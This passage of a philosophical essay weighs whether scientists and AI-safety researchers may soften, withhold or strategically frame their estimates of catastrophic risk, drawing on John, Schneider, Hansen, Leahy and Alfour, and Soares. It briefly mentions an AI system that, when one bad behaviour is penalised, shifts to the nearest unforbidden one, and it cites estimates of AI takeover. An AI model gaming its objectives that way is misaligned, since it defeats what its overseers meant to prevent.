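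Sidgwick's bridge example gives her little support. He allowed a person to break a generally useful rule only if she could expect few others to do the same. But her colleagues have read the same papers, fear the same headlines and often work for the same employer. If her reasons justify softening her estimate, theirs do too, and the exception soon becomes common practice. Coxon described something like this when he said that many senior people couch their phrasing to sound sensible. Sidgwick thought that a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that such an exception would do no harm. He also observed that professions that relax an ordinary moral rule for their own members have mostly done so for "the convenience of individuals" and not for the good of the community.

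An old objection to rule consequentialism is that following a rule is irrational when the researcher knows that breaking it would do more good. The best answer in her case is that she seldom knows this. She could not tell whether her interview would raise or lower the risk, and a rule that has generally worked is a better guide than a guess she is only 51% sure of. When she has strong evidence, as the epidemiologist does about the hospitals, she can make an exception that she would be willing to announce in advance.

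Paul Christiano, the safety researcher on OpenAI's board, had earlier proposed another way for a consequentialist to be trustworthy, which he called integrity. Hoffman quotes its central idea in *Taking integrity literally*. Christiano compares the consequences of his options, but when he imagines choosing one, he pretends that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would. Suppose a researcher is tempted to tell a journalist that there is no risk, to keep the journalist's readers calm. Under Christiano's method, she has to imagine that the readers know she would say this whether or not it was true. Her statement would then calm nobody, so she has no reason to make it. But if she refuses to publish the steps for assembling a pathogen, she loses nothing by letting everyone know that she refuses such requests.

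Christiano defends the pretence by pointing out that people learn what to expect of one another from past dealings, reputation, tone of voice and experience of similar people. He also argues that lies which are hard to detect are not much safer than others, because people who do catch one treat it as stronger evidence of the liar's character. Yet he would probably lie if he didn't want to answer a question and refusing would give the answer away. Researchers can easily find themselves in that position. If a reporter asks whether last night's test went badly, "no comment" will suggest that it did. A researcher can avoid this by refusing to comment on any test, good or bad, but only if she starts doing so before a test goes badly.

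*Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* points out that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids it to protect their reputation. If so, a consequentialist might do the most good by becoming a person who doesn't consider lying. She would miss the rare occasions when a lie would help, but she would probably have failed to recognise most of them.

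### The objection to Government House

Bernard Williams thought there was something wrong with a secretive elite even if its calculations were correct. In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he and Amartya Sen used the name "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a British colonial governor, for an outlook that favours arrangements in which a utilitarian elite controls a society whose majority may not share its beliefs. Singer described the officials Williams had in mind as people who taught simple rules to those they ruled, broke the rules themselves when they thought it best, and kept quiet about it. Researchers who agree among themselves on how much the public can cope with are in a similar position, because they are deciding what other people may know about a danger to those people's lives.

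De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept much of this, including that officials who discuss their plans only with one another easily persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone, because nobody who would suffer from a mistake is there to point it out. They add that most people would prefer doctors and politicians not to deceive them, and that on some versions of utilitarianism this preference counts even if nobody ever discovers the deception. But they think stronger reasons can outweigh these. In the interview with Walker, Singer said that the belief in one nation's right to rule another was objectionable but not essential to esoteric morality.

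That reply works better for the general than for a research company. The general hides one act of mercy from people whom, by assumption, it does not endanger. Employees who hide their risk estimates are keeping them from people whom the company's work might kill. The employees may also lose their jobs if the work stops, so they are badly placed to judge whether everyone else is better off not knowing.

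Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defended the more general requirement that moral rules be suitable for people to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to others, which John Rawls traced to Kant. A policy of falsely reassuring people whenever they might panic fails this requirement, as it fails Bok's test. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that the requirement settles by definition a moral question that needs an argument, namely whether some acts are right only if they stay secret. A person can answer yes without making a special case of herself, provided she accepts that others in similar circumstances may also do the same thing in secret.

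They also found a difficulty in Hooker's view, which lets people break an otherwise good rule to prevent a disaster. Sometimes the action that prevents one disaster would cause another if it became known. A regulator who learns that a sound bank is briefly short of cash may have to lend to it secretly, because an announcement could start a run on the bank. Hooker's exception then seems to call for the secrecy he objects to. A researcher who expects a warning to cause a disaster could claim the same exception, but if keeping an estimate secret would let a disaster happen, the exception gives her a reason to publish.

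Cholbi's *What's wrong with esoteric morality* defines an esoteric theory as one that, if true, would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. Williams thought that utilitarianism had in effect disappeared if nobody was supposed to think like a utilitarian. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, following Derek Parfit, answer that a theory can be the best one even if most people would do better to believe another. That may answer Williams's objection, but a researcher who reassures the public needs people to believe her, and they will have less reason to if they know she holds such a theory.

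Good evidence that benevolent deception works is hard to find. When Walker asked Singer for a historical example of a success, Singer could not think of one on the spot, though he was sure some existed. Walker could think only of failures, such as official advice early in the coronavirus pandemic that masks did not work, which he suggested may have been meant to save supplies for medical staff. He also noted that successful deceptions may never come to light, so the known cases probably make deception look worse than it is. But that secrecy also leaves advocates of deception with few successes to cite.

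### Silence, misleading and lying

This argument justifies silence much more easily than lying. The epidemiologist who waits two days before giving her warning gives no one a false belief, and she can openly explain the delay afterwards. A researcher who says that she does not discuss her personal estimates can also defend her policy openly. Both can still speak if they turn out to be wrong about the effects, which matters a great deal when they are guessing. Silence is harder to justify when people rely on someone to speak up, as they do on the dam inspector, because it then misleads them.

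Misleading people takes more justification. People who hear the lecture that covers only fraud, bias and lost jobs may vote or invest on a false idea of what the lecturer fears. If they find out, they will stop trusting her to choose what to tell them, though they may still believe each sentence she says. A consequentialist cannot excuse her just because each sentence was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention a Catholic textbook of medical ethics that allowed a nurse to tell a feverish patient that his temperature was normal, if she silently added that it was normal for someone in his condition. The patient is as misinformed as he would be without the silent addition.

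Lying is usually worse than leaving something out. A listener who suspects that a speaker has left something out can ask her directly, but if she would lie in reply, he can't rely on her answer. To justify a lie, the harm she predicts should be grave, imminent and well supported by evidence, and she should have no way to decline to answer. Someone hiding a friend from a murderer at the door may meet all these conditions, but a researcher who fears that an honest answer might somehow hasten a catastrophe in the next thirty years meets only the condition that the harm be grave.

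## The case that individual honesty is not the right standard for science

The public learns much of what it knows about catastrophic risk from institutions, whereas defenders of a duty to warn and consequentialists both start with an individual researcher deciding whether to say what she believes. Suppose a member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, presents its latest report to journalists and gives a figure for sea-level rise that she thinks is too low. The philosopher Stephen John thinks that keeping her own view to herself may have been the right thing to do, though someone who values candour will want to know why she did.

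John argued in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, open, honest or transparent, and that insisting on these virtues can be dangerous. He still thought scientists should be honest by default, but he didn't think they owe the public honesty regardless of how it affects what people learn.

### How people learn from experts they cannot check

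In *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023), Carrie Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, set out John's argument before criticising it. A reader who hears that the IPCC expects the seas to rise cannot check its models, so if she believes the panel, she relies on two assumptions. The first, which John calls the sociological premise, is that scientific institutions work well enough that the panel would not say this unless the claim met scientific standards. The second, his epistemological premise, is that she should accept claims that meet those standards.

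People can reject either assumption and keep the other. Many climate sceptics accept scientific standards but suspect that climate scientists make their claims for financial or political reasons. Most of us would see no reason to believe a horoscope even if we were sure that the astrologer had followed the rules of astrology perfectly.

Neither assumption is about what any particular scientist believes. John therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask scientists to be sincere, meaning to say in public what they privately believe. Pupils learn biology from a creationist who teaches evolution without believing it, because what she tells them meets scientific standards. Sincerity can also lead a scientist to announce a hunch that nobody has reviewed.

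John's argument against openness depends on the claim that many people have a false picture of how science works. In 2009, just before an international climate summit, someone published thousands of emails hacked from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Moore quotes one in which Phil Jones, the unit's director, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another in which he promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report. Several inquiries found no wrongdoing, but people who imagined that scientists share everything and welcome every critic thought the emails revealed fraud.

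A person can trust climate scientists for good reasons and still lose that trust easily. If she thinks good scientists are never stubborn, learning how stubborn they are will shake her trust, even though a new theory often needs stubborn defenders while the evidence comes in. Trinity College Dublin's *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* (2026) similarly reports that people who see unfinished research often take scientists' hesitation for weakness. John accepted that openness might eventually give the public a better picture of science, but he doubted that this benefit must outweigh the short-term harm when sceptics can use each disclosure to delay action on the climate.

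John used "honesty" to mean reporting one's uncertainties and the limits of one's data, which is narrower than not lying. Governments want clear answers, and they may treat an admission of uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. In such cases John would allow a scientist to give a more precise figure than the evidence supports, if that gets people to believe the important truth. He called this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. His example is a shepherd who sees one wolf and shouts that a pack is attacking, because nobody would come for one. The villagers are wrong about the number of wolves but right that the sheep are in danger, and they save the flock.

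He still held that scientists should not engage in "wishful speaking", which is making poorly supported claims for some purpose other than informing people. For example, a climate scientist should not invent a flood risk to get a carbon tax passed.

### When a scientist disagrees with the consensus

Suppose a panel of virologists estimates a 2% chance of a pandemic worse than the 1918 one in the next ten years, and one member thinks 10% is closer to the truth. If a journalist asks her for the panel's view, then by John's reasoning she should say 2%. The panel has tested that figure against the evidence and her colleagues' objections. Her own figure has not passed that test, but the journalist will assume that anything she says on the panel's behalf has.

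That seems right as far as it goes, but the virologist doesn't have to choose between the two numbers. She can say that the panel's estimate is 2%, that hers is higher, and that nobody has reviewed her reasons. Figdor points out that reporters routinely write "The IPCC said X", which they can sincerely assert whether or not they believe X. A statement labelled as a personal view is not wishful speaking, since she knows what she believes. The journalist may still print only the 10%, so the virologist has reason to be careful about volunteering it, but not to pretend that she agrees with the panel.

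The panel's estimate also depends on its members being sincere with one another. If each gives her colleagues the figure she expects them to settle on, their agreement is not evidence about the risk. John's argument applies to what scientists tell the public, and it would fail if they were insincere with their colleagues.

There is no consensus to report on some catastrophic risks. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Nobody could reasonably infer that the field had tested Hubinger's claim that the chance was above 10%, or LeCun's reassurance. If these researchers had kept quiet until the field agreed, the public would not have known about the disagreement.

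### James Hansen's 99%

The best-known dispute of this kind followed James Hansen's testimony to a Senate committee in June 1988, when he directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. According to ThePrint's *There was a warning about climate change in 1988. It was right*, he said he had "99% confidence" that the warming was a real trend and "a high degree of confidence" that the greenhouse effect was causing it. Even a carefully worded probability can change its meaning when other people repeat it, and later accounts often merge Hansen's two claims. Craig (2008), for example, wrote that Hansen had been "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the earth.

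Other climate scientists thought Hansen had claimed more certainty than the evidence allowed. Hugh Desmond reports in *The ethics of expert communication* (2023) that they complained he had not conveyed the ranges of uncertainty that the best models produced. Hansen replied that he was only trying to describe the research accurately. Carbon dioxide in the air had risen from 280 parts per million in the nineteenth century to 350 in the mid-1980s, and given what physicists knew about the greenhouse effect, he found it "just inconceivable" that this was not affecting the climate. He thought that dwelling on the gaps in the direct evidence would have been less honest.

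John's argument can be used both to criticize Hansen and to defend him. Hansen gave his own assessment before his field was ready to endorse it, which John warns sincere scientists against doing. But if a confident number led senators to believe something true, John's case for well-leading seems to permit it. John's rule against wishful speaking would settle the matter only if we knew whether the claim was well established in 1988, which Hansen and his critics disagreed about.

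Hansen turned out to be right. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018) concluded that greenhouse warming was already detectable when he said it was. It also corrected his main projection to reflect the climate influences that actually occurred, and the corrected projection gave a warming of 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, close to the measured rate. This vindicates his judgement about the climate, but it can't show that he was justified in claiming 99% confidence rather than, say, 85%.

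Desmond thinks the dispute shows that honesty and transparency are different. An expert who advises the public has to choose between conveying everything scientists know, including the gaps, and giving people something they can act on. Weather forecasters mostly do the second, and nobody calls them dishonest for leaving out the equations. So Desmond, unlike John, sees no need to give up honesty. He asks whether the expert is persuading people, which leaves them able to make an informed decision, or manipulating them, which doesn't. Hansen does well by that test because he told the senators what he believed and they could ask his critics.

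### Good news and bad news

In *Lying increases trust in science* (2025), Byron Hyde, a philosopher of science at Bangor University, tries to explain what he calls the transparency paradox: trust in science requires transparency, but being transparent about science, medicine and government can reduce trust. He argues that openness about good news raises trust, while openness about bad news, such as a conflict of interest or a failed experiment, lowers it. In Bangor University's *Why being open about science can make people trust it less*, he gives the example of an American law that exposed doctors' ties to drug companies from 2013. Trust in doctors fell, he argues, because many patients had assumed that doctors had no such ties.

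Despite his paper's title, Hyde calls it a "fake solution" for scientists to report their good news and lie about the rest, though that would be right if trust were all that mattered. Most people think such lies are wrong, and the truth usually comes out. Lying also wouldn't fix the cause of the problem, which he thinks is that people expect scientists to be impartial and never make mistakes. He would rather teach them that scientists have biases and get things wrong but can still do good work. People who know that would have less reason to be shocked by the next disclosure. In *Political polarization of trust in science* (2026), he later blamed the same misunderstanding for political divisions over science and noted that trust and distrust had both increased.

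But education is slow, and John was worried about decisions that cannot wait for it. Hyde also acknowledges that the evidence on openness is mixed.

Hyde discusses bad news about scientists. A warning of catastrophe is bad news about the world, so a virologist who warns of a pandemic gives nobody a reason to think less of virologists. Hubinger's post contained both kinds of bad news, because he said that humanity was in danger and that his own company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If readers trusted Anthropic less afterwards, it may have been because they understood him. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) describes transparency as an ethical obligation, and on that view scientists owe the public such information even when sharing it makes them less trusted.

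### Whether people trust procedures or persons

George Barimah thinks the sociological premise of John's argument describes trust too narrowly. People are annoyed when a thermometer gives a wrong reading, but they feel betrayed when they find that a health official has misled them, which suggests that they expected more of her than reliable information. Barimah's *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (*Science and Engineering Ethics*, 2024) argues that experts who advise the public invite its trust and so take on a duty to be sincere, honest and transparent. People deciding whom to believe want to know whether an expert is honest and has their interests at heart, as well as whether her claims met scientific standards. A scientist who never addresses the public has not invited its trust, so Barimah's argument does not oblige her to speak publicly.

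Barimah also thinks John drew the wrong lesson from the hacked emails. The East Anglia scientists had not been open, and one had refused to share data with a critic because "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Barimah believes that if they had explained from the start how they weighed the evidence, there would have been no damage to repair. He may be right, but determined sceptics could have misread those explanations too.

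Joshua Kelsall rejects John's conclusion that honesty is not a basic obligation, and calls him an epistemic paternalist, meaning someone who would manage what people hear for the sake of their own beliefs or welfare. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2021), Kelsall argues that expert authorities have strong duties of openness, honesty and transparency because they hold positions of public trust. This argument fits a chief medical officer better than a professor with no official role. A private company's researchers hold no public office either, but if the company asks people to rely on its assurances about safety, it is hard to see why its duties should be weaker.

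Paternalism is sometimes easy to sympathise with. Desmond imagines a fire at a crowded rock concert, where announcing it might start a stampede. If the organisers say that a band member has been taken ill, they manipulate the crowd, even if they mean well. They could instead say that there is no time to explain and ask everyone to trust them and leave, so that the crowd would know they were withholding something. Desmond warns that paternalists easily overestimate how well they can judge what is good for others. *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth* (Director, 2023) allows officials to lie only under "very narrow and rare conditions".

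Figdor accepts both of John's premises but thinks the argument needs a third, that people should put scientific institutions and their standards ahead of the alternatives. Someone may agree that the IPCC does proper science and still believe her church or favourite news channel over it. Figdor therefore doubts John's diagnosis and thinks trust in science is fragile because scientists now compete with many other sources for people's attention. She sees openness as one way to win back respect. Journalists, who were never deferred to as much as scientists, already work this way. *The New York Times* explains why it withholds a source's name and how it verifies reports from Ukraine. The newspaper's example doesn't prove that openness works, and Figdor concedes that it may not persuade everyone.

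Figdor also denies that the creationist teacher shows anything wrong with sincerity. The teacher took a job that requires her to say things she rejects, and she might lose it if she stopped. Figdor thinks such cases show only that people will sometimes be insincere to avoid bad consequences for themselves. An employee who plays down her fears in public because her employer expects it is in much the same position, and few people would call that good scientific practice.

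### Whether well-leading differs from misleading

The shepherd who shouts about a pack of wolves is lying, even though he means well. John condemns wishful speaking because it "disrespects audiences by treating their beliefs as mere means". Figdor replies that the shepherd does the same. John can answer that the shepherd wants the villagers to believe something true, that their sheep are in danger. But the shepherd wants them to believe it so that they will save the sheep, which is not an epistemic purpose.

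The villagers may also act on the false part of what he told them. A man who would have faced one wolf with a stick might stay home if he hears there is a pack. Someone who gives a government a falsely precise estimate of a catastrophe takes the same risk, because she cannot foresee every decision officials will base on it.

Moore agrees with John that openness can cause misunderstanding, but denies that well-leading is a workable answer. It fails once the audience knows about it, and it requires an audience that already trusts the speaker. Climate scientists needed help communicating with people who did not trust them, and such people will feel vindicated if they catch a scientist exaggerating. Moore says John's argument reads at times like a defence of the doctors who hid cancer diagnoses, who also distrusted the people they were supposed to inform.

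Close scrutiny by outsiders can make experts perform worse. Moore cites an economist's finding that clients who make fund managers explain their strategies can get lower returns than clients who only check the results, because the managers start choosing strategies that look sensible to the client. But clients can check a fund's returns each year, while nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a forecaster was any good. People have to judge her by her reasons and methods, which they can't do if she hides them. Moore adds that distrust can be useful because it leads people to scrutinise experts and set up safeguards that make them more trustworthy.

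### How much to disclose

Kristen Intemann, in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication* (2024), accepts that many people have a false picture of science but denies that this justifies hiding scientists' value judgements from them, such as how much evidence to require before calling a chemical dangerous. If someone stops trusting a competent and honest scientist because he wrongly thinks that good science involves no values, his distrust is unwarranted. Intemann concludes that openness has undermined his trust but not *warranted* trust. Unwarranted distrust may still lead people to ignore a flood warning, however, and John's worry was that warranted trust can itself be fragile.

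Her stronger argument is that concealment lets the false picture persist. Some climate sceptics dismiss climate models for predicting short-term regional weather badly, though the models aren't meant to do that. Scientists who go along with such misunderstandings make further disappointment more likely. People also notice values that officials don't mention. During the coronavirus pandemic, many could see that advice on isolation put public health ahead of their income or their children's schooling.

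Intemann asks scientists to disclose the judgements that could foreseeably affect a listener's decision, but not every judgement they make, since a full list would only confuse people. A toxicologist should say whether she was more worried about missing a danger or about banning something harmless. Similarly, a researcher who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is between 2% and 10%, and says 10% because she would rather raise a false alarm than miss a real danger, should say so.

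Even this can be hard to apply, because experts have to judge what matters to audiences who differ widely. Someone who shares John's doubts about transparency can use a test that the philosopher Annette Baier proposed for trust in general. She thought a trust relationship is morally corrupt if it depends on something that would destroy the trust once the trusting person found out. Friends who plan a surprise party pass, because their friend will still trust them afterwards. A health official fails if the public's trust depends on not knowing the answer to an awkward question, even if the official would answer it truthfully but is relieved nobody asks. A company also fails if its customers trust it only because they haven't heard what its own safety researchers expect.

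## Avoiding lies while choosing what to say

Many researchers who speak in public say nothing they believe to be false, but choose what to emphasise, whom to tell and when, according to the effect they hope to have. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. It also draws an analogy with AI. If engineers penalise a system for one kind of bad behaviour, it will probably turn to the nearest kind they forgot to forbid. Similarly, a person who wants to deceive without lying can do so by choosing which truths to tell.

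### Schneider's double bind

In a 1989 interview with the journalist Jonathan Schell for *Discover* magazine, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the temptation to play down doubts. He said that as a scientist he had in effect promised to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and caveat, but as a human being he also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. Reducing that risk required public support, and therefore a lot of media coverage, so he said scientists had to offer scary scenarios and simple, dramatic statements, and say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, he said, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

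Opponents quoted the passage for years, usually without its last sentence. In 1996 the business professor Julian Simon told readers of *APS News*, a physicists' newsletter, that Schneider had said "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider replied in the same newsletter that he had never said this, and Simon admitted this to the editor. Bunting (2003), in *No grey areas in a green's world*, reported that the passage had appeared in more than one version and in hundreds of publications, including *The Economist* and a taxidermy website.

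Critics who only dropped the last sentence quoted Schneider's words accurately but still misled their readers. The full quotation doesn't entirely clear him, though, because he had just described playing down doubts as something scientists have to do. He told Bunting that he meant this as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. His record supports this, since he also criticised environmental groups that "very often grab the worst case", but a reader of the interview could easily have missed the joke.

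His solution was for scientists to look for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, such as driving fast through fog on a road that may end at a cliff. He also wanted them to back up their short statements with articles and books that contain the caveats, for anyone who wants to know more. When they give a probability, he wanted them to say how far it rests on their own judgement.

Longer documents help only the people who read them. A viewer who hears a scientist for ten seconds on the evening news will not look up a book, so what she says in those ten seconds must not be misleading on its own. The documents are more useful to journalists and officials, who can check what a scientist told them against what she has written elsewhere.

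The climate scientist Simon Donner later suggested that researchers picture a continuum from science to advocacy and choose a place on it after examining their own motives and the research on communication. A hydrologist near the science end tells a town only how likely a flood is. She moves toward advocacy if she says that the odds worry her, and further if she says that the town should build a levee. At the far end, she campaigns for one. The continuum helps her decide how far to go beyond the facts, but no place on it guarantees honesty. She may leave out the most alarming fact while claiming only to report the facts, and she may campaign for a levee while stating the odds exactly as she sees them.

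### The case for asking for less

Suppose a researcher gives AI a 10% chance of killing everyone and would halt its development if she could. She doesn't expect any government to do that this year. A legislator has given her half an hour to discuss his bill, which would make companies test whether their models can help people make biological weapons. She thinks the bill would lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. If she asks for a halt, he may decide that she is a crank and stop listening to her about the bill. If her frankness cut the bill's chance of passing from 50% to 40%, 800,000 more people would die in expectation, and she would gain nothing because a halt wasn't available.

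People often ask for less than they want because they think they might get that much. For example, someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour might campaign for $15. That is honest as long as the campaigner doesn't hide the preference for $20 elsewhere.

The researcher may also doubt that a halt would go well, since it could push the work underground or into countries with looser rules. She might want everyone to stop and still oppose every halt that a government is likely to attempt. "We should stop" would then be a poor summary of her views.

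In the comments on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined to call publicly for a ban. The researcher expected such a statement either to go unnoticed or to reduce their influence inside the company, where they thought they were making AI safer. They also thought a few more names would add little, since Geoffrey Hinton had already warned the public. In their view, audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. If audiences did assume this, such reticence would mislead nobody. But the researcher conceded that people who took a recent podcast interview as completely frank might have drawn false conclusions from it.

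In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, habryka and OliviaJ discussed how open people in government should be about their motives. OliviaJ used to complain about their silence but became more sympathetic after moving to Washington. She may have learned how real the constraints are, or picked up the habits of the people around her.

### What concealment does to everyone else

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, attacked the tactical approach in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted to stop all progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things humans can) but publicly praised weaker measures. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards, or a pause, if their models become dangerous enough. Politicians who heard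 the praise concluded that there was an acceptable way to keep developing AGI. Leahy and Alfour said that hiding beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people "is lying", whatever the intention.

Many readers objected to calling such an omission a lie. Most people would call it misleading or, at worst, a lie of omission, and some omissions aren't even that. One reader gave the example of someone who takes an iron supplement once a week and never mentions it. People will assume that she doesn't take one, but she hasn't wronged them, because they have no stake in whether she does. But a legislator who asks an expert about the dangers of AI does have a stake in knowing which danger worries the expert most.

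In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, Alfour defined a lie as a communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He accepted that some lies are justified, such as lying to the murderer at the door, but wanted extremely high standards when the subject is human extinction. He also acknowledged that people can lie by accident under this definition. That is a good reason not to use it, since someone who explains herself badly needs different advice from someone who sets out to deceive.

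Leahy and Alfour made a better argument that does not depend on the word "lie". Suppose 60 of 100 safety researchers want a halt, but 55 of them mention only modest rules to legislators because a halt sounds extreme. A legislator who talks to all 100 will hear only five call for a halt and think it a fringe view. A halt sounds extreme largely because the other 55 have kept quiet, and their silence makes it harder for the five to speak. Leahy and Alfour said that people had repeatedly told them they were in a minority. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to researchers who felt trapped by that window, the range of views people can express without being dismissed as extreme.

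This argument works only if many people hold the hidden view, and Leahy and Alfour's evidence for that was private conversations rather than a count. Some of the people who replied simply disagreed with them. One thought good scaling policies could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator required them. Another would have pressed a magic button to stop progress towards AGI for fifty years, but saw little value in getting everyone to say so in public. A third wanted people to be open about catastrophic risk but not to endorse a pause they thought was bad policy. This person thought climate scientists had helped by saying climate change was real, but that pressure on them to say shrinking the economy would solve it had done harm. The distinction is sensible, because a researcher's estimate of the danger draws on her expertise, while whether governments should halt AI also depends on politics,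 which she may understand no better than anyone else.

Leahy and Alfour also accused Paul Christiano of "the loudest silence". He answered that he often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and that he usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. He had not been silent about the risk itself. Around the same time, a campaign group whose director also worked at Conjecture hired a truck to circle London's Parliament Square and play a video in which Christiano gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover and a 50% chance of doom overall.

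Even with a recording, people can disagree about whether someone has hidden a view. When a senator asked Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, about apocalyptic risks from AI, he said he didn't know. One reader of the essay had written that it is a lie to answer a direct question by implying that the risk is lower than you privately believe, and another replied that Matheny's answer seemed to fit that description. A third watched the video and thought Matheny was uncertain only about how soon advanced AI would arrive. A fourth pointed out that two other witnesses had just played down the apocalyptic risks, and thought Matheny had avoided the question. If he believed those witnesses were wrong, his answer may have been literally true, but it left the senators with a false impression of what experts thought.

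### Soares on courage

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that people are being cowardly if they hide their main worry behind a more palatable one, and that listeners respond better to the main worry. The first claim is moral and the second is empirical, so someone can accept either without the other. If hiding the worry is wrong, it may be wrong even when it works. But if the only problem is that it doesn't work, a lobbyist with evidence that it does can ignore Soares's advice.

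Most of the essay supports the empirical claim. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official expressed much more worry about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reported that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky approached roughly seven national security professionals for endorsements of their blunt book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

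In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a reader who liked the essay found this evidence only moderately convincing, because authors and publishers work hard to collect strong endorsements. Soares had acknowledged some of this selection, noting that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Those members, who were in a good position to know, presumably still expected to suffer for speaking frankly.

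Other readers thought Soares was confusing candour with confidence. He had advised people to present the danger as obvious, but one critic replied that a listener who doesn't find it obvious will wonder whether the speaker thinks he is an idiot. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty, and that by courage he meant naming the real problem, which people can do politely. He was worried about people who spend so long wondering whether the risk is 25% or 90% that they forget to say that either would be outrageous. Yet the difference can affect what a person can honestly recommend. Another commenter explained that someone who puts the risk at 25% can expect a badly designed halt to make many possible futures worse, and so cannot honestly tell officials just to stop.

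The hardest case to interpret is SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to name extinction explicitly and demand stronger rules. One drafter took the veto as proof that this advice was wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industry regulation, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual safety reports. His description understates what the bill required. According to The Nation (2024), it would have made developers of the largest models provide "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and be able to shut them down.

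A commenter who defended the drafters argued that a stronger bill would have been easier for opponents to attack. It was also hard to see whom a stronger bill would have won over, since AI companies and investors were already lobbying against the weaker one. Soares recalled telling the drafters that a blunter bill would be less likely to pass but would do more for public understanding. If he did say that, he conceded much of the tactical case for a weaker bill, at least to people whose aim was to pass one. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* takes the failure of even a moderate bill as a sign that moderation gains little. One veto can't settle whether that is right, because nobody knows how a blunter bill would have fared.

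No one had to hide their fears to get a modest bill, because a politician can hear those fears in full and still choose a bill he thinks will pass. *SB 1047 our side of the story* traces the bill partly to a meeting where a woman explained AI risk to a state senator, who took her concerns seriously.

There is also some evidence that more palatable arguments don't win people over. A campaigner who spent about a year at the group PauseAI had expected to recruit people through their other objections to AI and tell them about extinction later. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI, while policy organisations act as if the difficulty were persuading them. If he is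 right, a researcher who leaves out extinction to seem respectable is withholding the information her listener most needs.

The harm that frankness might cause also changes over time. One commenter had met strong resistance to the word "extinction" in a report written mostly in 2023, and thought that honesty and effectiveness had conflicted then but no longer did in 2025. Another thought opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which would mean blunt speakers deserve little of the credit. Opinion has moved further since. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed a statement asking for government help to build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Elmore, in *Overton window shift amnesia*, describes a former White House AI czar who had wanted to "let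 the private sector cook" and later endorsed an article calling for an immediate stop if the chief executives' warnings were true. A researcher who kept quiet in 2023 for fear of ridicule should at least check whether that fear is still justified.

### One briefing told three ways

The researcher with half an hour to discuss the biological weapons bill could use the time in several ways. Suppose that one percentage point of her 10% estimate of extinction risk comes from weapons that people make with AI's help. The other nine come from AI systems escaping human control, which the bill does nothing about.

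In one version of the briefing, she talks only about weapons. She explains how a model might help someone make a pathogen, says the danger is serious, and urges the legislator to support the bill. In another, she says the same but adds that she has larger worries about losing control of AI, which the bill would not address, and offers to come back and discuss them. In a third, she also tells him that she puts the chance of extinction at 10% and would halt AI development if she could, but that she supports the bill because it would help a little.

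Only the last version is fully candid. When she mentions larger worries without giving her estimate, she withholds something, but the legislator knows there is more to ask about. If she discusses only weapons, whether she misleads him depends on what he thinks he is hearing. If he invited her as a specialist on biological weapons, he has no reason to draw conclusions about her other views. But if he asked what worries her most about AI, he will leave thinking that weapons do and that the bill deals with the worst of the problem. She can foresee this, and if she left out her main worry so that he would think so, she has deceived him even though she said nothing false.

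He might then ask whether passing the bill would make people safe. She can answer easily if she has already mentioned her larger worries. Otherwise, she must either lie or admit that she left out a danger nine times as large.

A commenter suggested that the DeepMind researcher make a similar compromise by mentioning in passing on a podcast that stopping would be better, then discussing technical work as planned. The researcher thought a company might refuse permission for further interviews. That would be a real loss, but a company that forbids the remark is using its researchers' reputations to reassure people, and listeners who don't know about the rule can't take it into account.

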